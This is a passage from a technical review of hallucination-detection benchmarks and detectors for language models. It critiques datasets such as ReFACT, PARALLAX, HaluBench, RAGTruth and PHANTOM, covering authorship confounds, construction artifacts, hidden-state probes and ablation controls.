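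SHEEP mostly avoids this problem because its task is to find the wrong words within an answer. The same person wrote the correct words around them, so recognising the writer doesn't help to locate the error.

### Average scores and rankings

A detector's average score on human-written errors does not reliably predict its average score on model errors. When Gemma3 had to name the type of error in each answer, its accuracy was 0.66 on human-written answers and 0.46 to 0.57 on answers from the five models. HalluShift++, a detector that uses a model's internal signals, had almost the same F1 on human-written answers (0.203) as on random model answers (0.204). But in a version of the task that ignored error types, it caught 85% of the wrong tokens in human-written answers and 67% in the random model answers.

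To test whether human-written answers rank judges the way model answers do, the developers used ten vision-and-language models as judges and computed each judge's F1 in each language. They correlated the 40 scores on human-written answers with the 40 scores on each model's answers. The correlations ranged from 0.71 for Qwen3-VL to 0.92 for Llava. Correlations between scores on two models' answers were mostly between 0.66 and 0.83. The developers conclude that human-written answers are as good a test as answers from any one model. That seems right on average, but Gemma3's and MiniCPM's answers both predicted scores on Qwen3-VL's answers better than the human-written answers did (about 0.77 against 0.71).

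These correlations are between scores, however, not rankings, and they pool four languages. Suppose judge A scores 0.30 in French and 0.60 in English on human-written errors, while judge B scores 0.35 and 0.65. On a model's errors, the two judges' scores are swapped. Their ranking reverses in both languages, yet the correlation across the four pairs of scores is 0.95, because both judges do better in English.

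Even without a language effect, a correlation of this size leaves room for reversals. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs of judges that keep the same order is

share in the same order = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where r is the correlation. The average r for human-written answers is about 0.81, which gives 80%, so one pair in five would change places. The judges also range from 2 to 38 billion parameters, and size alone may account for much of the stable order. A user choosing between two detectors of similar quality would get less help from the human-written set than the correlations suggest.

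The ten judges are all the same kind of detector. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on SHEEP with a wider range of detectors, including probes, fine-tuned models and taggers that use only the text. The 27 teams received model-written answers for training, and the human-written answers appear only in the test set. The best average correlation between predicted and annotated errors was 0.58, but this overall figure does not show whether the detectors ranked in the same order on both kinds of answer.

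*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on real and planted errors in image captions. Annotators corrected captions by Gemini-3-Pro with as few changes as possible, and these changes mark the real errors. Gemini-3-Flash then planted new errors in the corrected captions. Gemini-3.1-Pro had an F1 of 0.66 on the planted errors and only 0.12 on the real ones, but the 15 detectors ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, ranking in the middle on real errors and second from last on planted ones.

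Real errors are rarer, which may explain some of the drop in F1, since F1 depends on how common errors are. Real errors also tend to occur where the image is hard to read, and a detector may misread the same place. A planted error instead replaces a detail that the corrected caption had right. A model planted these errors, but people who plant errors also choose details they can see and understand.

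### From images to text-only answers

Most detectors tested on SHEEP receive the image, which serves as a source document, so their scores are weak evidence of how well zero-context detection works. The exceptions are the competition's text-only taggers, which judge a description without the image.

Some of the error types have counterparts in text. An invented object resembles a confabulation, and a blue shirt described as green resembles a same-frame error. Misread signs and miscounted objects have no close equivalent in an answer about history or law. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an earlier competition on text in 14 languages, reports that annotators often disagreed about which words were hallucinated, so annotator disagreement occurs with text as well as images.

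The correlations are less likely to carry over. A judge that interprets images accurately should do well on both human and model errors. A text-only detector must rely on facts learned in training, and the two kinds of error may differ more in whether the detector has learned the relevant facts. People tend to falsify facts they know, while a model tends to make errors about facts it never learned, which a similar model used as the detector may not have learned either. If so, human-written errors would make text-only detectors look better than they are, especially those with the same gaps as the model they check.

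### ReFACT's altered science answers

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) built *ReFACT*, a text-only dataset, from r/AskScience, a moderated Reddit forum for science questions. They took the top-scoring answers to well-rated questions, kept those of 500 to 1,000 characters, and altered a few words in each.

People wrote the original answers, but a language model, Gemma-2-27B, altered them. In 527 answers it negated a sentence, for instance changing "a very small chance" of a copying error in DNA to "no chance". In the other 474 it replaced a term, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA". A separate classifier removed replacements that were only synonyms. Annotators then kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, false and correctly marked, and they rejected more than 40% of a batch of 400.

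Pairs of annotators agreed on 73% of a sample of 100 items. If each accepted about 58% of the items, as in that batch, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, so chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.44. Some of the false answers may therefore be debatable, and the true ones may be too, because their main support is that Reddit users rated them highly.

The models did five tasks:

| Model | Judge one answer | Pick the true answer of two | Find the negated sentence | Find the replaced term | Restore the term |
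|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.15 | about 0.03 | near 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
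| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

All scores are accuracies. Wang and colleagues give a chance level only for judging answers. The other estimates assume that an answer has six or seven sentences and about 30 terms that could have been replaced. (For restoring the term, the text of the paper gives Gemma-3-27B 0.44 instead of the 0.24 in its results table.)

Judging a single answer is zero-context detection. The smallest models performed at chance, and the best scored 0.71. Llama-3.3-70B caught 90% of the altered answers, but its precision of 0.62 implies that it also flagged about 55% of the originals. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

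Some low scores reflect a failure to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-1B never found the negated sentence, although a random choice would succeed about 15% of the time. The prompt required the model to copy out a sentence, and it probably failed to do so.

Wang and colleagues find it paradoxical that picking the true answer from a pair was harder than judging a single answer. They report that GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.53, but they seem to have averaged F1 over classes in one task and not in the other. Its accuracy fell less, from 0.67 to 0.60.

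Comparing two answers should be easier than judging one. If a model judges each answer with the same independent, normally distributed error, an accuracy of 0.67 on single answers should rise to about 0.73 on pairs. Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.65 to 0.71, as this calculation predicts. Llama-3.3-70B fell to 0.50, and its other scores suggest that it nearly always chose the same letter, A or B, whatever the answers were. A detector that scores each answer separately would not have this problem.

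They also argue that larger models don't overcome a basic weakness, because at every size more than half of the wrong guesses about the replaced term pointed to something unrelated to the error. But that share can stay high even as the number of wrong guesses falls, and Gemma-3's accuracy on this task rose from 0.10 at 1B parameters to 0.46 at 27B.

### What a small edit controls for

The two versions of a ReFACT answer cover the same topic, are nearly the same length and share most of their words, which the same person wrote. A detector that responds to length, hedging or general style should score them about equally. The pairs would be a good test for DGI, especially those with a replaced term, since many of these replacements are same-frame errors.

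But Gemma-2 wrote all the altered words, and they appear only in the false answers, so the authorship confound remains, though it is limited to a few words. A detector could flag a false answer because a term is improbable in its context, or because a negated sentence clashes with the rest of the answer, without any scientific knowledge. Negation alone is also a cue, because more than half of the false answers contain a negated sentence. It points to false answers here but to true ones in TruthfulQA.

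Some replacements may also be easy to spot. The instructions to Gemma-2 included sample replacements such as "echo neurons" for "mirror neurons" and "stabilitylines" for "driplines", which are closer to invented terms than to same-frame errors. The prompts for finding the error also tell the model that someone changed the answer, so it can look for signs of editing instead of a false claim.

*DetailVerifyBench* deals with such traces in image captions by showing GPT-5.2 the altered text without the image and removing every error it finds. This works because captions should be checked against the image. In a text-only test, the same filter would also remove errors that a detector could find by knowing the facts.

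A better control for ReFACT would be edits that leave an answer true. Wang and colleagues could have used the synonym replacements they discarded, which were made by the same editor and changed a similar amount of text. If a detector scored those answers as badly as the false ones, it would be detecting the edit rather than the factual error.

| | SHEEP's human-written answers | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|
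| Who wrote the false words | People | Gemma-2 |
| Who wrote the surrounding text | The same people | Reddit users |
| True version of the same answer | No | Yes |
| Models' own errors for comparison | Yes | No |

SHEEP can be used to check whether results on human-written errors predict results on models' errors, but it can't isolate an error's effect on a detector's score because it lacks a true version of each answer. ReFACT comes much closer to isolating that effect. However, it contains no natural errors, so it can't be used to test whether its results carry over to them.

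A text-only dataset could combine the two designs. Researchers would collect a model's natural errors and have an editor correct each with the smallest possible change. The same editor would then plant equally small errors in true answers from the same model. The edited version would be true in half of the pairs and false in the other half, so traces of editing would no longer predict the label. Comparing the two halves would also show whether planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones.

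## A text-only control across six benchmarks

A detector's high score means little if a crude comparison of texts scores just as well. In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran such a comparison alongside 22 detection methods on six benchmarks: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions), a set of legal questions, and two that supply a source document with each answer, HaluBench and RAGTruth. They conclude that flaws in benchmark construction explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection, and that most established detectors perform near chance without those flaws.

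The paper covers 12 open models, but it reports results for all 22 methods and all six benchmarks only for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The other 11 have results for four methods on TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

### Two probes on hidden states

To train a probe, researchers have a language model read labelled answers and record its hidden state for each one. In Llama-3.3-70B this state is a vector of 8,192 entries, which changes as it passes through 80 layers. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which computes

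score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that the score is close to 1 for fabricated answers and close to 0 for grounded ones.

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, reads the state at the answer's last token in a single layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose the layer by cross-validation, which gave layer 56 on TruthfulQA.

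Their own probe, DRIFT, uses the change in the hidden state between layers. It reads the state at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth (layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 in this model). If a two-entry state were (1, 2) at one layer and (3, 1) at a later one, the probe would receive the difference, (2, −1). Its input has 49,164 entries, or 6 × (8,192 + 2), which is consistent with one difference for each of the six pairs of layers, plus two summary numbers per pair.

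Taking differences does not seem to help. A variant that concatenates the four states averaged 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench across the 12 models, compared with 0.669 and 0.879 for DRIFT. This is unsurprising, because any weighted sum of the differences is also a weighted sum of the states.

### What the control compares

The control, called TxTemb, measures word overlap between answer texts and uses no hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.77 on HaluBench, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

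Similarity between the two answers in a pair can't produce these numbers by itself. For example, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" share two of their four distinct words, so a simple overlap measure gives 0.5. If both answers in each pair receive that pair's score, the grounded and fabricated groups have identical lists of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

To score one answer, the control must compare it with something fixed. If the comparison is with the reference answer, "U.S. Highway 60" scores 1 and "U.S. Highway 70" scores 0.5, so the control ranks them correctly. It would rank nearly every pair correctly this way, because it uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector does not have.

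Hussain and Kantarcioglu mark the control as not applicable to RAGTruth, which has no reference answers. This suggests that the control does need reference answers. However, if it compared each output directly with the reference, its AUROC on HaluEval should be almost exactly 1, because the grounded answer is the reference, but it scored 0.98. Direct comparison also makes the lower scores on the other benchmarks hard to explain, except on TruthfulQA, where a question has several true answers and most of them differ from any single reference.

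A classifier trained on the wording of single answers would fit the TruthfulQA score better, since the six surface features of Namjoo and colleagues reached 0.715 on that benchmark without a reference answer. But such a classifier could also run on RAGTruth. The control's scores are therefore weak evidence about what a detector could learn from an answer's wording alone.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a possible artifact when a method's AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's. On HaluEval, a method would need an AUROC of at least 1.03 to avoid the flag. The maximum is 1, so even a perfect detector of fabrication would be flagged. An AUROC close to the control's also doesn't show that a method relies on wording, especially if the control has the reference answer and the method does not.

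A fairer control would receive the same text as the detector. Comparing which answers each method gets wrong would then show more than comparing their AUROCs, because a detector that relied on wording should fail on the same answers as the control.

### The reference answer in the prompt

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that four of the six benchmarks embed the correct answer in the input prompt. They call this teacher forcing, a term for feeding a model a fixed text instead of having it generate its own. Any detector that scores text from an unknown author must read that text, so teacher forcing in this sense is ordinary zero-context detection. It leaks the correct answer only if the prompt contains that answer alongside the one under test.

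The benchmarks don't require a prompt to contain both the true and the false answer. HaluEval and TruthfulQA store them separately. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform that includes HaluEval, puts either factual or hallucinated content in each prompt and asks the model which it is. If a prompt in *PARALLAX* contained both answers, that was a choice made in designing the evaluation.

The paper also describes the problem as a hallucinated answer joined to the prompt. According to the paper, the hidden states then partly encode whether the text matches what the model learned in training. But a zero-context detector can legitimately flag an answer because it doesn't match the model's knowledge.

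The most direct evidence of an artifact is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, in which DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on answers the model generated itself. The drop is consistent with much of the 0.96 having come from the difference between HaluEval's bare phrases and ChatGPT's longer false answers. However, the new answers also contained different errors, which may have been harder to detect for other reasons.

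### Results on the six benchmarks

The table gives the AUROC for selected methods on Llama-3.3-70B. SelfCheckGPT used ten new samples per answer. Activation variance, one of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods, scores how much the model's internal activations vary.

| Benchmark | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT | Activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
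| Legal set | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth | n/a | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Most of the published detectors scored near chance on every benchmark. If leaked answers had inflated their scores, they should have done well on the leaky benchmarks and badly on the others. Six methods reached 0.86 or more on HaluEval, five of them Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own and the sixth HaMI, a supervised probe from 2025. On the legal set, the control reached 0.89 while both probes stayed close to 0.5, so a probe does not necessarily benefit from a difference in wording that the control can use.

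The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. They suggest that several high HaluEval scores are unreliable and that many published detectors failed in this implementation, but they don't show that artifacts produced those detectors' published scores.

A sampling temperature of 0 may have contributed to the failure of methods that depend on repeated sampling. The paper's reproducibility notes give this temperature for all generation, and it makes a model choose the most probable token every time. SelfCheckGPT relies on differences between samples, but its ten samples would be practically identical at this setting. Elsewhere the paper refers to ten "stochastic samples", so the setting may not have applied to every method.

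The paper's text also overstates how badly methods without labels did on HaluBench. SelfCheckGPT (0.54) and INSIDE (0.50), which uses the spread of internal states, were at or near chance, and HalluShift (0.31) was well below it. But MIND and HaloScope both scored 0.67, and a measure built from token probabilities reached 0.76.

According to the paper's conclusion, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the scores in its results table range from 0.39 to 0.78. The lowest is from PRISM, a supervised probe, and the highest is from activation variance. The paper does not explain the 0.78, which would be by far the best result on what it describes as the hardest benchmark.

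Other figures in the paper also disagree. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table meant to verify high scores. That table also implies a control score of about 0.98 on MedHallu, not 0.71. When trained and tested on HaluBench, DRIFT scores 0.804 in the transfer matrix and 0.915 in the main results. Small differences between methods in this paper are therefore not worth interpreting.

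TruthfulQA provides the best evidence that probes can detect something beyond wording. SAPLMA's AUROC there ranged from 0.634 on Gemma-3-4b to 0.874 on Qwen2.5-72B, and the three models with at least 70 billion parameters averaged about 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the other nine. All 12 models read answers with the same surface cues, so cues alone would not obviously favour the larger ones. Larger models know more facts, which would help a probe that reads knowledge from their hidden states. (They may also have memorised more of TruthfulQA, which has been public since 2021.)

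### HaluBench's altered answers

On HaluBench, by contrast, DRIFT scored 0.896 with Gemma-3-4b and 0.900 with Phi-4-mini, almost as high as its 0.915 with Llama-3.3-70B, which is about 18 times larger. If the score depended on knowing facts, the larger model should have had a clear advantage. Training the probes on 20 labelled examples also worked about as well as training them on 400. Both results suggest that the true and false answers differ in some obvious way.

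Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless treat HaluBench as "live generation", meaning answers that a model wrote freely, and regard the 0.91 as free of artifacts. Marín instead groups HaluBench with HaluEval as benchmarks whose false answers a language model wrote on request.

The original paper shows that Marín is almost entirely right. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled HaluBench from six existing datasets:

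| Source | Items | Origin of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | ChatGPT, told to write false answers |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 1,000 | GPT-4o, told to alter a correct answer |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 1,000 | GPT-4o, told to alter a correct answer |
| COVID-QA | 1,000 | GPT-4o, told to alter a correct answer |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 1,000 | GPT-4o, told to alter a correct answer |
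| RAGTruth questions | 900 | Natural errors by six models |

Only the RAGTruth items, about 6% of the total, come from models answering normally, and 160 of those 900 answers contain hallucinations.

For the four sources with altered answers, Ravi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, its correct answer and the supporting text, and asked how to change the answer subtly so that it would be wrong but still look valid. They kept 500 answers from each source unaltered and altered 500 others, so the true and false answers belong to different questions. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of 200.

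One question asks which team kicked the longest field goal in an American football game, and the altered answer, "Rams", is false. The passage reports a 42-yard field goal by Kansas City and a 41-yard one by the Rams. Without the passage, a detector has no way to identify the game, and "Rams" is as plausible as the right answer. Other alterations leave a clue in the answer itself. A question about PepsiCo asks for revenue divided by the average value of its property and equipment, and the false answer is "3.7%", although such a ratio should not have a percent sign.

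About two thirds of HaluBench comes from the same HaluEval questions on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu dismiss their own probe's score of 0.96 as an artifact. They seem to have used about 500 HaluBench items, judging by the training sizes and the width of the confidence intervals. If they drew these at random, about 335 came from HaluEval. Their transfer matrix also suggests this overlap, because a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, the highest score for any transfer between benchmarks. They explain this as transfer "within the same regime", although they classify HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as live generation.

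The control's score of 0.77 on HaluBench should also have been a warning, since it scored lower on MedHallu and TruthfulQA. The probes beat the control by 0.14, which shows that they used something beyond word overlap, but that could be answer length or format.

Having the models write new answers to HaluBench's questions would also have caused a problem, because Ravi and colleagues' labels apply only to the stored answers.

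Ravi and colleagues' detector, Lynx, shows why the difference between altered answers and natural errors matters. They trained Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples, most of which came from the same datasets and included GPT-4o's alterations. After training, its accuracy with the source document supplied rose from 69.4% to 86.4% on DROP and from 85.0% to 97.5% on COVID-QA. On RAGTruth it fell from 83.8% to 80.2%, although a quarter of the training examples came from that dataset. Calling every RAGTruth answer faithful would have scored 82.2%. Training on altered answers may have taught Lynx to recognise alterations more than unsupported claims, though it may also have learned the format of the other datasets.

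### Natural errors in RAGTruth

Of the two document-based benchmarks, only RAGTruth consists of natural errors. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) collected 17,790 responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. All six models responded to the same 2,965 prompts. Each prompt included source material for one of three tasks: answering an everyday question from three retrieved passages, summarising a news article, or describing a restaurant or other business from structured data and customer reviews.

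Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and found one in 43.1% of all responses. The labels follow the faithfulness rule, so true claims that the source does not mention count as hallucinations. Niu and colleagues mark these cases so that users can treat them differently.

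Many of these errors are not apparent without the source. In one example, the passage gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and the response gives 20 to 32. Zero-context detection of this error would require knowledge of the recommended weeks. Checking the description of a particular bar would require knowledge of whether that bar has outdoor seating.

### Two conflicting results for probes

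Hussain and Kantarcioglu report AUROCs of 0.47 for DRIFT and 0.46 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth, and attribute the low scores to the benchmark. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) report 0.765 to 0.880 for their probes on the same benchmark.

In *SIRIN*, Parchiev and colleagues passed the source document, the question and the answer together through Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained classifiers, called probes, on its hidden states. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the answers. One probe used a learned weighting of all the tokens in the middle layer. Others fed an average over the tokens to CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One of the CatBoost probes also used measures of the model's attention to the source.

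The inputs in *PARALLAX* are less clear. RAGTruth's prompts contain the source material, so a detector that used the full prompt also had the document. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain their low scores by saying that "no answer text is present to exploit". This could mean that the prompt contained no reference answer, or that the probe did not receive the response it was scoring. If the probe did not receive the response, a low score would be almost inevitable. Six models responded to each prompt, so a probe that read only the prompt would give all six responses the same score and could at best learn which prompts tend to cause errors.

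The labels may also not match the responses. None of the 12 models in *PARALLAX* is among the six that wrote RAGTruth's responses. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses, they needed new labels. *ReDeEP* (2024) had the same problem with Llama3-8B and used three annotators with graduate-level qualifications to label the new responses by hand. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead kept the stored responses, then RAGTruth, like HaluEval, was not "live" for Llama-3.3-70B.

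The amount of training data also differs greatly. *LUMINA* (2025) gives RAGTruth's standard split as 15,090 training responses, about 5,000 for each of the three tasks, and 2,700 test responses. Parchiev and colleagues trained on the annotated training data, presumably from this split, and report each task separately. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on at most about 400 responses. With 500 test responses, the margin of error around 0.5 is about ±0.05, so DRIFT's 0.47 is consistent with chance. More training data might have raised it.

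But a small training set doesn't fully explain the result, because RAGTruth contains an easy cue. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 68.6% of the business descriptions but in only about 30% of the answers and summaries. A detector that only recognised business descriptions would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on the whole collection. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* calls using such information a question-side shortcut, because the information comes from the input and not from the model's knowledge. A supervised probe trained on 400 mixed responses should have learned this cue easily, but it stayed at chance. This suggests that the sample covered only one task, or that something was wrong with the inputs or labels.

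*SIRIN* also reports a result that does not depend on probes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judged the same responses from the text alone, with access to the source document but no training on RAGTruth, and scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on the three tasks. The errors are therefore detectable when a detector has the source, and the low scores in *PARALLAX* can't be a property of the benchmark itself.

### Authorship in RAGTruth

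The higher scores in *SIRIN* may also be partly misleading, because the six models hallucinated at very different rates, which partly reintroduces the authorship confound. On the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

Niu and colleagues published counts for each model and task, which can be used to calculate how much a model's identity could help a detector. Suppose a detector knows only which model wrote a response and scores it by that model's hallucination rate on the task, so responses by the same model get the same score.

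| Task | Author only | Probes in *SIRIN* | GPT-5.4-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.73 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.89 |
| News summaries | 0.78 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.82 |
| Business descriptions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The author-only figures cover the whole collection, where hallucination rates differ somewhat from those in the test split. For example, 29% of answers to questions contain hallucinations overall, but only 18% do in the test split. Even so, authorship alone could account for all of the probes' performance on business descriptions and most of it on summaries. The probes' lead of about 0.15 on answers to questions suggests that they detected more than authorship there.

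This objection applies less to GPT-5.4-mini, which was not shown the responses' labels and so could not learn which author was less reliable. Its scores on summaries and business descriptions are still close to the author-only figures, so the probes' similar scores do not prove that they relied on authorship.

Parchiev and colleagues avoid this problem by testing answers from a single model. They had Qwen3-4B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, and trained probes on its hidden states. The probes scored 0.74 to 0.78, while methods based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.59 to 0.69. The probes could not have benefited from recognizing which model wrote an answer, so they can detect some unsupported answers when they have the passage. The scores are lower than on RAGTruth's questions, but the dataset and the errors changed along with the range of models.

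Parchiev and colleagues could calculate a separate AUROC for each of the six models' responses in RAGTruth itself without any new annotation. GPT-4's figure would be imprecise, because it produced only 48 hallucinated answers to questions in the whole collection. The check would matter even more for a zero-context detector, because it could recognise a model's style without a source document and so reach 0.85 on the business descriptions with no information about the businesses.

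## Taking the source document away from detectors built to use it

A detector may receive the source document and make little use of it. On RAGTruth's business descriptions, probes that had the source scored no higher than a detector could by knowing only which model wrote each response. An ablation tests this directly by removing part of the input and measuring how far the score falls. Researchers run the detector on the same answers, first with the question and source, then with only the question, and finally with neither. If the score hardly falls, the answer's text is enough to predict the label, and a high score with the source doesn't show that the detector checked the answer against it. This comparison gives the detector only text it already had, unlike Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word-overlap control.

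Research on natural language inference used the method earlier and found a similar problem. To build SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of three labels, such as entailment or contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, report that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for one that also saw the premise. If the wording of the hypotheses were unrelated to their labels, the first classifier could only have guessed. The workers had probably left traces of the labels in their wording, as language models may when they fabricate on request.

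Researchers can run the ablation in two ways. They can train separate detectors with and without the source, which measures how well the remaining text predicts the label. Or they can train one detector on the full input and delete the source only at test time, which measures how much that detector depends on the source. A drop in performance is harder to interpret with the second method, because some of it may come from giving the detector a kind of input that wasn't in its training data.

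### False answers by Gemini

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura ran the ablation on probes for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents before it answers. Some probes use changes in hidden states, and others use the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into provisional probabilities for the next token.

In a stress test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a question, its source and its existing true answer, and wrote false answers of specified types that were meant to be hard to detect. True and false answers could be separated nearly as well from the answer alone as from the full input. Because Gemini wrote the false answers while the true ones already existed, the authorship confound could explain the result.

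Instructing a model to write a particular type of error can also leave a cue in the text. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, a language model wrote nine types of false answer to the same financial questions. Answers with a wrong number or name averaged 47 to 52 words, while two looser types averaged 87 to 89. For one type, a separate check found a hallucination in only 301 of 454 attempts. If researchers left the failed attempts in a test set and labelled them false, a detector that recognised the generator's style would score better on them than one that checked them properly against the source.

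### PHANTOM and answer length

Magata and Shimomura found a less extreme result on PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company and fund filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built it from short passages, which they later expanded into long contexts. According to *Beyond Binary Detection*, the passages had about 500 tokens and the final contexts 2,000 to 30,000, with the relevant passage near the beginning, middle or end. Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the true and the false answers, and human experts checked a subset.

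Each true answer has a false counterpart with the same question and source. The shortcuts that *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* describes, which depend on the question alone, therefore can't separate the two. Nor can authorship, since one model wrote both. But it wrote them for different purposes, and their lengths differ greatly:

| Words per answer | Shortest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
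|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 |
| Faithful | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 |

A rule that flagged every answer of more than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time. A rule that flagged every answer of at least 28 words would catch all the hallucinations, and at least two thirds of the answers it flagged would be hallucinations. The quartiles imply that length alone has an AUROC of at least 0.69.

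### AUPRC and the 80.6% share

Magata and Shimomura measure performance on PHANTOM by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, the share of fabrications caught, as the threshold changes. A common way to estimate the area is to rank the answers from most to least suspicious, note the precision at each fabricated answer, and average these values. If the order is fabricated, fabricated, grounded, fabricated, the precisions are 1, 1 and ¾, and the AUPRC is about 0.92.

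A detector that scores at random has an expected AUPRC roughly equal to the share of fabricated answers in the dataset, so AUPRC is hard to compare between datasets. In *HaluNet* (2025), a detector for Llama3-8B's answers had a lower AUROC on SQuAD than on TriviaQA (0.810 against 0.922) but a higher AUPRC (0.947 against 0.862), probably because more of the SQuAD answers were wrong.

On PHANTOM, a probe that used changes in hidden states had an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the gain above the baseline:

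share = (answer-only AUPRC − baseline) ÷ (full-input AUPRC − baseline)

If half of the answers were false, as in PHANTOM's pairs, the baseline is 0.5 and the full gain is 0.47. The answer alone then gains 0.806 × 0.47, or 0.38, which puts its AUPRC at about 0.88. (If only a fifth were false, the same share would put it at about 0.82.)

Magata and Shimomura call the remaining gap small but non-zero. It looks larger when measured by distance from a perfect score. Detection from the answer alone falls 0.12 short of perfect, and adding the question and source removes about three quarters of that shortfall, leaving 0.03.

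The ablation measures what a probe could learn from the answer text, which may differ from what the full-input probe relies on. The 80.6% therefore doesn't mean that the full-input probe gets four fifths of its performance from wording. Suppose a probe compared answers with the source, ignored their style, and scored 0.95. It would account for 96% of the gain, and the two shares would add up to more than 100% because both probes would catch many of the same false answers.

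Srikanth and Rudinger tested this difference in natural language inference. They kept the hypothesis and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from one in which an ox carries her through the Sahara. They chose examples that a classifier given only the hypothesis, or a simple word-counting model, had labelled correctly. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label after the edit and be wrong. The model given both premise and hypothesis was right on about three quarters of the 600 edited examples, although its accuracy fell to 42% on one type of edit.

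It had therefore learned to use the premise despite the cues in the hypotheses. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models sometimes do rely on such cues. The same edit would work on PHANTOM. An evaluator could change a figure in the filing to match a false answer and see whether the probe's score for that answer improves.

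### What the controls rule out

Magata and Shimomura used two controls to check for faults in the experiment. The first, a label shuffle, assigns the labels "true" and "false" at random before training. If the probe still beat the baseline on held-out answers, something in the procedure would be inflating its score, such as choosing its settings on the test data. The second, the hash-answer control, presumably replaces each answer with a meaningless string computed from it. If the probe still did well, it would be using something other than the answer's words.

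They conclude that the signal lies in the natural sequence of tokens in the answer. This makes a simple leak unlikely, but a construction artifact would produce the same result, because an answer's length and phrasing are part of its token sequence. Hashes are normally all the same length, so this control would remove the length cue along with the meaning.

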